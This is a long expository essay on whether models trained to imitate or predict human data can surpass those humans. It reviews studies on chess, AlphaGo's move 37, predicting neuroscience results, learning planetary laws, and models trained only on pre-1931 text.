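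Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model didn't improve on its data because stronger players' moves are less diverse. In their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes scattered errors, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than scattered errors. To test this, they measured the diversity of players' moves in common positions. Their measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every legal move equally often. On average, it fell as the rating limit rose, as they had predicted.

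This is fairly weak support, because it compares only three sets of games, which differ in skill as well as diversity. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measure leaves out much of the middle of the game. A wide spread of moves also doesn't guarantee that the most popular one is good. Another possible explanation is that a model this small, playing without seeing the board, can't get far beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. The experiment can't rule this out, since all the models were the same size.

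An artificial test supports the explanation more directly, because the researchers could vary the diversity themselves. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that the models did better than the people whose text they learned from.

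### New games without new strategies

The chess models produced sequences of moves that no one had played before, but so does almost every chess player. After about 15 moves, nearly every game reaches a position that appears nowhere else in the data. A new sequence therefore isn't evidence of a new strategy, which would have to be a plan or type of move that the players in the data didn't use.

The theory assumes that every player has faced the position in question, but most positions in a real game are new, so there are no votes to count. The model has to treat each new position as similar to others it has seen. When the researchers mapped the model's internal states, they found that it separated positions in which one side was already winning from openings that were nearly alike, so it seems to group positions in a meaningful way. In principle, generalising in this way could lead to a plan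 that none of the players would have chosen.

The researchers measured playing strength and didn't look for novel strategies. They state that removing errors is not evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". By their explanation, the model reached a rating of 1500 by playing moves that players rated 1000 also find, but less reliably. The model therefore played better than the players it imitated, but the experiment doesn't show that it found a novel strategy.

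### Averaging errors, choosing experts and combining skills

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people who supplied its data. Voting is the first, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject, and in skill generalisation, it combines what different experts know.

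Skill selection works because people write mostly about what they know. The proof that a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert assumes instead that every expert is equally likely to have written any given text. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor has the reverse record. If half the questions are legal and half are medical, each expert is right 60% of the time. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the legal texts and the doctor writes 90% of the medical ones, with the other expert writing the rest, a perfect imitator is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in each field, so it beats both experts overall without any change in temperature.

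Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the model can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question also writes more about it. In this example, the model's only advantage is breadth, since it doesn't outdo either expert in their own field.

To test all three routes, the researchers took a network of real facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a pretrained model couldn't already know the answers. They then simulated experts, each with their own mix of true and false beliefs, and trained language models to predict short paragraphs these experts wrote about the fictional world.

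In the voting test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. At a temperature of zero, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, a model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as the theory predicts.

In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct beliefs about only 1% or 10% of them. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate if the experts wrote mostly about their own areas. It did worse the more they wrote about other areas. In both tests, at least some of the experts knew the right answer.

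Combining skills was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Mira's teacher was Oskar, and another knows that Oskar was born in Velden. Neither can say where Mira's teacher was born, but a model that has learned both facts has the information to answer. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion weights on data that included 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. They then asked it questions that required facts from two experts.

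The model answered 34% of these correctly, while guessing from which names often appear with which relations would have scored 20%. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so its errors usually came from failing to combine them. Training on differently worded versions of the facts raised the score only to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate name first, such as Oskar, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into skill selection, because each step is then a question that some expert could have answered.

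Of the three routes, only combining skills gives answers that none of the experts could have given. In this experiment, the model produced new facts rather than new strategies, and it had seen tens of thousands of examples of how to combine two facts. But a new strategy could also be a new combination of familiar steps, so this is the most plausible route from imitating people to doing something none of them has done. The taxonomy doesn't cover "skill discovery", which the researchers leave to future work.

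### Learning chess from an engine

A model can play far better chess if it learns from a chess engine's evaluations instead of human moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from ten million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The model plays the legal move it scores highest. Unlike Stockfish, it doesn't search through possible continuations.

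With a little help from Stockfish, the model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. In overwhelmingly won positions, it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the model's top moves.

Against other programs, the model was rated 2299, below its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2713 against programs when it had as much time per move as it had for the estimates. The model's other rating was almost 600 points higher, but it came from different opponents, so it doesn't show that the model surpassed Stockfish. The gap between the model's two ratings shows how much a rating can depend on the opponents, which is also a reason not to take the ratings in Zhang's experiment too exactly.

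Ruoss and colleagues think that training on a teacher's evaluations is unlikely to produce a model much better than the teacher. One possible reason, based on the voting theory, is that a single teacher probably makes similar errors in similar positions, so voting would correct few of them.

When the model chooses moves that people wouldn't find, it is following Stockfish's judgements, not a strategy of its own. It also isn't a language model, because it learned to predict Stockfish's numerical evaluations rather than human text. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained on general text and then on following instructions. It played by continuing the written record of the game and was rated 1755 against chess programs. Its training text may have included games by much stronger players, so this rating doesn't show that it outperformed the players it learned from.

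However, a network doesn't need a stronger teacher to play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project that learned by playing against itself, with search guiding its training. The network plays at grandmaster level even without searching, and in a small test it won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

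### What produced move 37

The best-known example of a program going beyond human play comes from Go, in which players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in open space on the fifth line, and commentators thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

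After the match, Google announced that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google Arts & Culture quotes a professional player who attributes this figure to AlphaGo's calculations, so it is a program's estimate of human behaviour. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) rephrases it as one in 10,000 human players, which sounds more like a count of what people do.

The figure doesn't show that no human could have found the move, because Google gives the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. The professional's opinion is stronger evidence. They said that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would ever have made it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that the program was creative.

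AlphaGo's design lets us separate what it learned by imitation from what it learned in other ways. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, a few months earlier. They first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, much as Zhang's models did for chess. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time.

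The researchers then trained a copy of this network with reinforcement learning, which is now also used in language models' post-training. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded for winning. It won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only learned to imitate people. The researchers used the copy to generate 30 million more positions from self-play, and trained a separate value network on them to predict the winner.

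During a game, AlphaGo also searched. It simulated thousands of continuations, and at each step it followed the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average result of that move so far, and a bonus for exploring it. If P is the probability that the imitation network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had tried it, then

bonus ∝ P / (1 + N).

The search therefore starts with moves that people would probably play, but it can go on to others. If a move has a probability of 1/2 and the search has tried it 4,999 times, it gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 1/10,000. If the unlikely move then leads to good positions, the search returns to it more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

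Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network suggested better candidate moves for the search than the stronger self-play network did. They presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. However, a value network based on self-play judged positions better than one based on imitation.

A pure imitator at near-zero temperature would never have played move 37, because it would have chosen the move people were most likely to play. At a temperature of 1, it would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 tries. If the version of AlphaGo that played Lee worked like the published one, it chose the move because its search and value network rated it highly despite its low probability.

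Before the match, Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, explained in *AlphaGo* (2016) that the program played against itself because the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them". In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he described move 37 as going beyond imitation to an entirely new strategy, but argued that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

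AlphaGo's successors didn't need human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after three days of training against itself, beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero learned chess in the same way. MIT Technology Review credits it with discovering strategies that took people millennia to develop, and Hassabis adds that it also found new ones, even though people had already analysed chess heavily with engines.

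## Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

AlphaGo needed search and self-play to go beyond its human examples. Scientific papers let us test prediction alone, because they report results that the writers learned only by running an experiment. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can predict such results better than neuroscientists.

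### Choosing between two abstracts

Their test, BrainBench, involves picking the real abstract from a pair in which the other has an altered result. The real abstracts were published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team altered 200 of them, changing the result but not the background or methods. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or replace "decreases" with "increases" and adjust later sentences to match. GPT-4 altered another 100.

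In an invented example, researchers teach mice to escape a maze, then silence a group of brain cells while the mice sleep. In one version, the mice are slower to find the exit the next day, so the cells strengthen new memories. In the other, the mice are faster, so the cells weaken new memories.

People read both versions and choose one. For a model, the researchers calculate the perplexity of each version and count the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. Suppose the model gives "slower" a probability of 1/4 and "faster" 1/16. Later in the sentence, it gives "strengthen" 1/2 in the first version and "weaken" 1/4 in the second. These words add 3 bits of loss to the first version and 6 to the second. If each abstract has 200 tokens and the other 198 add 597 bits to each, the average losses are 3 and 3.015 bits per token, and the perplexities are 8.00 and 8.08. The version with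 "slower" counts as the model's choice because its perplexity is about 1% lower.

This scoring suits the question because it uses the quantity that pretraining lowers. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or write an answer, so the test works on base models. Six of the 15 models in the main comparison were also post-trained for chat or instructions, and they scored about three percentage points lower than their base versions, so post-training can't be the source of the skill.

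The models averaged 81.4% on the 200 pairs written by people, and each model beat the experts' average of 63.4%. The 171 experts were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, and averaged about ten years' experience in neuroscience. Random guessing would score 50%. If test-takers guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, these scores would mean that the models knew 63% of the answers and the experts 27%.

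### Could the models have remembered the answers?

A model might pick the real abstract only because that abstract was in its training data. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on a text with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. They found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

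But the check can't detect every kind of exposure. For Galactica, a model built for science, the researchers knew which articles were in the training data, and those articles scored about the same on this measure as articles that weren't. They suggest that a model stores a paper that appears once in its training data as part of a general pattern. It's equally possible that the measure misses weaker memorization.

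The dates are better evidence. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, the training data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended in 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. (The cut-off for Mistral, the other family of models, is unknown.) Drafts of some papers may have been online earlier, but then the models should have done better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and they didn't.

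In another control, the researchers tested whether the models were just picking the more natural-sounding sentence. They removed the background and methods and left only the individual sentences that contained a changed result. The models did much worse, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract. The models also did worse when the researchers replaced the rest of the abstract with sentences from other papers in the same subfield, though not as badly as with no context. Context therefore helps partly by indicating the general topic and partly by describing the particular study.

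The researchers also compared confidence with accuracy, using the gap between the two perplexities as the model's confidence. The model was right more often when the gap was larger, just as the experts were right more often when they rated their confidence higher. This shows that gaps as small as 1% aren't mostly noise. The model could still have memorised the results, though, which would also produce large gaps in favour of the right answer.

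### Small models that read only neuroscience

The firmest evidence against memorisation comes from models whose training data the researchers chose themselves. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million weights, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The preprint reports that a 774-million-weight version trained on the same papers reached 72%. With 200 questions, a score can easily shift by three points either way by chance, so the larger model's lead over the experts is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

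The small model did this well only with a tokeniser built from neuroscience text, which kept more technical terms whole. It did worse when trained on the same papers with GPT-2's standard tokeniser. A standard GPT-2 trained first on web pages and then on the papers scored 63.5%.

These models had no post-training and saw no general web text, and their training set excluded preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. Next-token prediction on older papers was enough to match experts, and a larger network trained the same way beat them. The training set contained about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles. At ten articles a day, a person would need almost 34 years to read the full articles alone.

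### Models that read backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), Luo, Ramscar and Love trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with the characters in reverse order, so that "the mice were slower" became "rewols erew ecim eht". They reversed the test abstracts too. The backward models predicted their text less well than the forward models predicted theirs, but they did just as well on BrainBench, and the largest backward model beat the human experts.

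Nobody would expect a person to learn neuroscience from two decades of papers with their text reversed. The researchers argue that transformers can find patterns in any sufficiently structured input, so the models' success with language is poor evidence that they process it as people do. A scientist reads about the method before predicting the result, but a backward model reads the conclusion before the method, so its score for an abstract depends partly on how well the method fits a result it has already read.

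Probability theory makes the equal scores less surprising. Suppose a tenth of papers use a certain method and half of those report a certain result. Then a twentieth of all papers have both. If a fifth of all papers report that result, a quarter of those must have used the method, and 1/5 × 1/4 is also a twentieth. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that this holds for texts of any length, so a perfect predictor would give a text the same perplexity whatever order it predicted the tokens in.

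Their paper also corrects the earlier experiment. Its models had no marker for the start of a text, so the forward models were never scored on the first token or the backward models on the last. The two groups also used different tokenisers. The researchers trained new models without these flaws, this time reversing the order of the tokens and leaving each token intact. Forward and backward models again did about equally well on BrainBench. In the first experiment, the backward models had agreed less with people than the forward models had about which questions were hard, which seemed to support the idea that they used a non-human method. But in the corrected experiment, there was no significant difference in agreement.

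People may also be better at working backwards than the argument assumes. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) cites Shannon's experiment, in which people scored only slightly worse at predicting the previous letter than the next one, even though they found it much harder. But guessing letters in ordinary English is very different from learning a science in reverse.

The reversed models learned this skill from text in a form that people could hardly use, which suggests a non-human way of learning. They are weaker evidence about how a model that reads forwards makes its choice, since it could still weigh methods and results much as a scientist does. Nobody has traced that computation in the way researchers have traced addition.

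The pattern of mistakes also suggests that models and experts may approach the questions differently. In the original BrainBench study, the correlation between which questions models and experts found difficult was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. But the experts gave 1,011 answers across 200 questions, and about five answers per question is too few to measure difficulty reliably, so the true correlation between models and experts is probably higher.

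### Was the comparison fair?

The altered abstracts may contain clues left by the editing, such as an awkward phrase or a result that no longer quite fits the opening. Removing the context showed that awkward phrases in the changed sentences can't explain most of the models' success. It couldn't rule out a mismatch with the opening, because removing the context also removes that clue. Scientists usually write the abstract once they know the result, so even an honest account of the background may hint at it.

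The models also beat the experts on the pairs that GPT-4 had altered, so the result doesn't depend on the habits of one group of editors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the gap was smaller on those pairs. The experts could also use any traces left by the editing, so such traces don't in themselves make the comparison unfair, but they make it less certain that the models were predicting the experiment's outcome rather than detecting an edit. A cleaner test would use descriptions of the experiment written before anyone knew the result.

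The choice of experts also matters. Each person answered questions from across neuroscience, so a memory specialist might have had to judge a study of spinal injury. When the researchers kept only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question, accuracy rose to 66.2%, still far below the models. Even that group included people who rated their expertise at only about 50 out of 100. The study therefore shows that models beat neuroscientists across the whole field, but not that they beat the few people who work on the exact problem. Those people might also do better with time to consult the literature, which the rules didn't allow.

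Picking the right result from two is also much easier than proposing it. The test-taker can see from the wording of the options which brain region matters and what the researchers measured, and only has to decide the direction of the effect. Luo and colleagues hope that future models will generate several possible results and judge how likely each one is.

### Other sciences and newer models

Harder questions have produced much lower scores. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require an explanation or a number. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%, while experts scored about 20%. The models generally did best on multiple choice and worst on numbers, as we would expect if the objection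 about picking is right.

The experts in this study were also much better than the models at judging when to trust their own predictions. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. A difference in how the two studies measured confidence may explain why this seems to contradict BrainBench. BrainBench calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas *SciPredict* asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out.

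Results from AI research are more favourable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could predict which of two research ideas had worked better. In language processing, it picked the right one 64.4% of the time and clearly beat human experts. Both ideas in each pair came from conference papers, so there was no altered abstract to detect. But the system combined a search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 similar pairs, so training on next-token prediction alone didn't produce this result.

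In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed newer models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen 82% of the time. It was much less accurate about how much the score would change. Real outcomes accounted for only half of the variation in its predictions, and it underestimated large changes. The study did not compare the models with humans.

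Reasoning more before answering improved the strongest models' predictions. Luo and colleagues had suspected that it wouldn't help in neuroscience, where they think prediction depends on many weak, noisy signals from different subfields. Changes to a computer program may be easier to reason through step by step.

These later studies tested models with post-training, so they provide little evidence about what prediction alone can teach. BrainBench and the small models trained on neuroscience papers remain better evidence. They show models outperforming humans at choosing between possible findings, where the original researchers could learn the answer only by experiment. The models' advantage probably comes from combining weak patterns across more papers than anyone could read, but no experiment has yet tested this by varying the number of papers.

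People designed every experiment and wrote out both results, so the models didn't produce a novel strategy. The scoring also favours findings that fit the existing literature. Luo and colleagues point out that a result a model predicts with high confidence may be only a small advance, while one that contradicts its prediction could be a breakthrough.

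## Planetary orbits and dated text: can a predictor find a theory missing from its data?

Kepler and Newton could both say where a planet would be next month, but only Newton could say why. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to forecast its position very accurately. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples:

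F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. A model trained to predict planets' positions might learn only something like Kepler's ellipses, or it might also learn something like Newton's law.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer on them with next-token prediction. The model had 109 million weights, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small. Its 20 billion training tokens recorded positions and the time between them, but no masses, forces or words. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, to turn positions into tokens.

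The model predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. For the next position, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model generalised from a few examples of a new task. A model that had learned Newton's law should, like a person who knows it, need very few examples to work out the forces in a solar system. They fine-tuned the model on the orbits of our own planets, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, even though the true force always pulls straight towards the sun.

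They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of the model's predictions. It returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include the distance.

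As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times, so the search itself worked. The strange formulas probably aren't laws that the transformer computes, because the search always returns a formula, even when the predictions follow no consistent law.

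The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal move. But when the researchers fine-tuned models to reproduce the board, the resulting boards often had wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense because telling apart boards with the same legal moves does little to improve a prediction of the next move.

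Training on prediction still helped the Othello model. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer with no earlier training. The orbit model shows more clearly that a method can fit its own data almost perfectly and still do worse than the human theory on the next problem. Vafa and colleagues think their models rely on separate rules of thumb for each task, and compare this with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin's team found in language models doing arithmetic.

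### Was the orbit test fair?

The model had little need to learn about forces to predict its training data. The simulated planets didn't pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a model could predict the positions perfectly using Kepler's laws. Newton also had evidence from the moon, the tides and falling bodies, and needed one law to explain it all. The researchers tried a version with two bodies of similar mass and got another wrong formula, but those orbits are ellipses too. A model might learn a single law from more varied data, but this experiment doesn't test that.

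Another problem with the test of the force's strength is that nobody could calculate the force from a planet's path alone. When the sun is much heavier than the planet, the planet's mass affects the force but not the path, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is harder to move in the same proportion. The researchers dealt with this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. The model then had to store a different constant for each of 1,000 systems, whereas the comparison program received the masses directly. The model also did badly in the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1.

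Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it. They asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. They failed to recognise that it applied, which is a different weakness from not having learned it. This result also makes it less likely that size alone would fix the problem.

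In the Othello experiments, the researchers scored models on whether they treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. The untrained transformer matched the trained one on the first measure and beat it on the second, yet it was much worse at learning to answer new questions about the board. A low score on this kind of probe is therefore an uncertain guide to what a model has learned.

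### Getting a transformer to represent forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original model received its data. Space was divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the model had to learn from examples which bins were close together. They examined the trained model that Vafa's team had released and found that its map of space was still badly distorted, so it couldn't have calculated gravity, which requires reliable distances.

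In smaller experiments, using fewer bins improved the map most. More data also helped, with diminishing returns. Representing each token with more than about eight numbers made little difference. Those experiments varied only one aspect of model size, so they don't show how a much larger or deeper transformer would do.

Liu and colleagues then replaced tokens with exact coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to handle its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Two are enough to predict the next position with Newton's law, as one step of an orbit shows. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), a planet is at (1, 0), and the units make the sun's pull at that distance 1. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 earlier, then without the sun it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) in the next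 step. Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on its circular orbit.

When the model could see only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal state almost perfectly. When it could see 100, they could read the force less accurately but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The version that saw 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's method, and it predicted better than the version that used forces, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's in this case. The result also means that the less general method can be one humans already know.

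This shows that a transformer can represent forces, but the researchers had to help it. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and every orbit in their data had the same sun, so the model never had to infer a mass. As they acknowledge, their method finds only quantities they know to look for, and the model doesn't produce an equation. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

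### The Einstein test

In the orbit studies, people who knew the answer searched for it inside a model. A more direct test of discovery is to train a language model only on text written before a known discovery and see whether its output includes that discovery.

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said (artificial general intelligence). The idea is a little older, since researchers who train models with such cutoffs cite a 2025 *TIME* profile of Hassabis for the "Einstein test". His test allows any kind of AI system, so passing it wouldn't by itself show what next-token prediction can do.

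In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models would fail. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a model might work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally incapable of proposing those assumptions, because Einstein had too few observations to generalise from.

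This argument rests on one historical case, not an experiment. In it, "data" mainly means observations, but the text available in 1911 also included physicists' arguments, puzzles and thought experiments. A model could learn from these how people had arrived at earlier explanations. A test with dated text could show whether that would be enough.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't unlearn that a world war followed.

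### Models that have read only old text

Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich therefore trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each, on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. They built the models to help historians study what people in the past believed and expected, more than to test whether a model can invent something new.

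*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

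Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on inventions after the cut-off, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They report no results for these, but they did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models solved slightly more. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. The decoder is a sensible use of an old idea in an unfamiliar notation, but it is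 far from an invention like Turing's.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the closest attempt at the Einstein test by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked it to explain them. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing physics that was plausible for the period but showing no sign of understanding how the phenomena were related.

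Even the one near miss is weak evidence. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so pre-1900 text already contained a related idea. Later knowledge may also have reached the model in post-training. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer of GPT-1900, a version of Hla's model with 3.3 billion weights, used answers written by modern language models to train it to follow instructions.

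### How later text gets in

Old documents often contain newer material, such as a modern editor's introduction, and catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains it about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

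Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, then checked it for leaks of later text. The model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a journal that started before 1913. The catalogue dated every volume by the year of the first, so later volumes got into the training data.

They also questioned several dated models about historical events before and after their cut-offs. The models gave the correct year and details for at most 0.1% of the later events, but they also did poorly on earlier ones. Before post-training, Talkie correctly answered only 2.9% of the questions about events before its cut-off, and TypewriterLM 0.9%. A model with such poor recall could have been trained on text about many later events without the test detecting it.

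A second check measures, in bits per byte, how poorly a model predicts descriptions of events from each year. For both Talkie and TypewriterLM, this error rises around the cut-off, as it should. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese up to 1840, found a gradual rise that began before that date. The court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820, because officials didn't compile those for the next reign until 1856. A model may therefore have learned less about the years just before its cut-off than the date suggests, and those years matter most when the test is about the next discovery.

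### What a sound test would need

Experimenters should fix the cut-off and the target discovery before training, then search the training text for parts of the discovery and for versions of it in other words. By Hassabis's cut-off of 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity, the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a prediction that gravity bends light. A model that went on to reach general relativity would have done something remarkable, but much of the conceptual work would already be in its data. Experimenters should also decide in advance whether combining facts from separate papers counts as a discovery.

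The prompt can also give away the answer. Hla's prompt included the thought experiment of a person in a lift, which helped Einstein develop general relativity. Someone who already knows the theory can hardly avoid choosing helpful hints, so a fairer prompt would use only problems that physicists of the time considered open, stated in their own words.

The main test should use a base model, both to isolate the effect of next-token prediction and because post-training often introduces modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues reduced this influence by building their model's practice answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages. However, a base model is harder to question, and it may take many samples to find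 out what it can do.

Experimenters then have to count the model's wrong theories. They should expect some, because *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) derives a limit on how much probability a model can give to true discoveries relative to false conjectures. But if a model writes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the result owes much to what the physicist already knew. Experimenters should instead select theories using evidence from before the cut-off. For general relativity, one such piece of evidence is Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this before 1900, so experimenters could rank all 10,000 theories by how well they explain it without arbitrary adjustments.

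### What a small model's failure would mean

A small model's failure shows only that one combination of model, text and prompting didn't produce the discovery. Nearly all the physicists who could read the same papers in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and today's models trained on dated text are much further from it than those physicists were. On the harder part of a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would score about 25%, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM scored 28% and Talkie 36%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than either, scored 52%.

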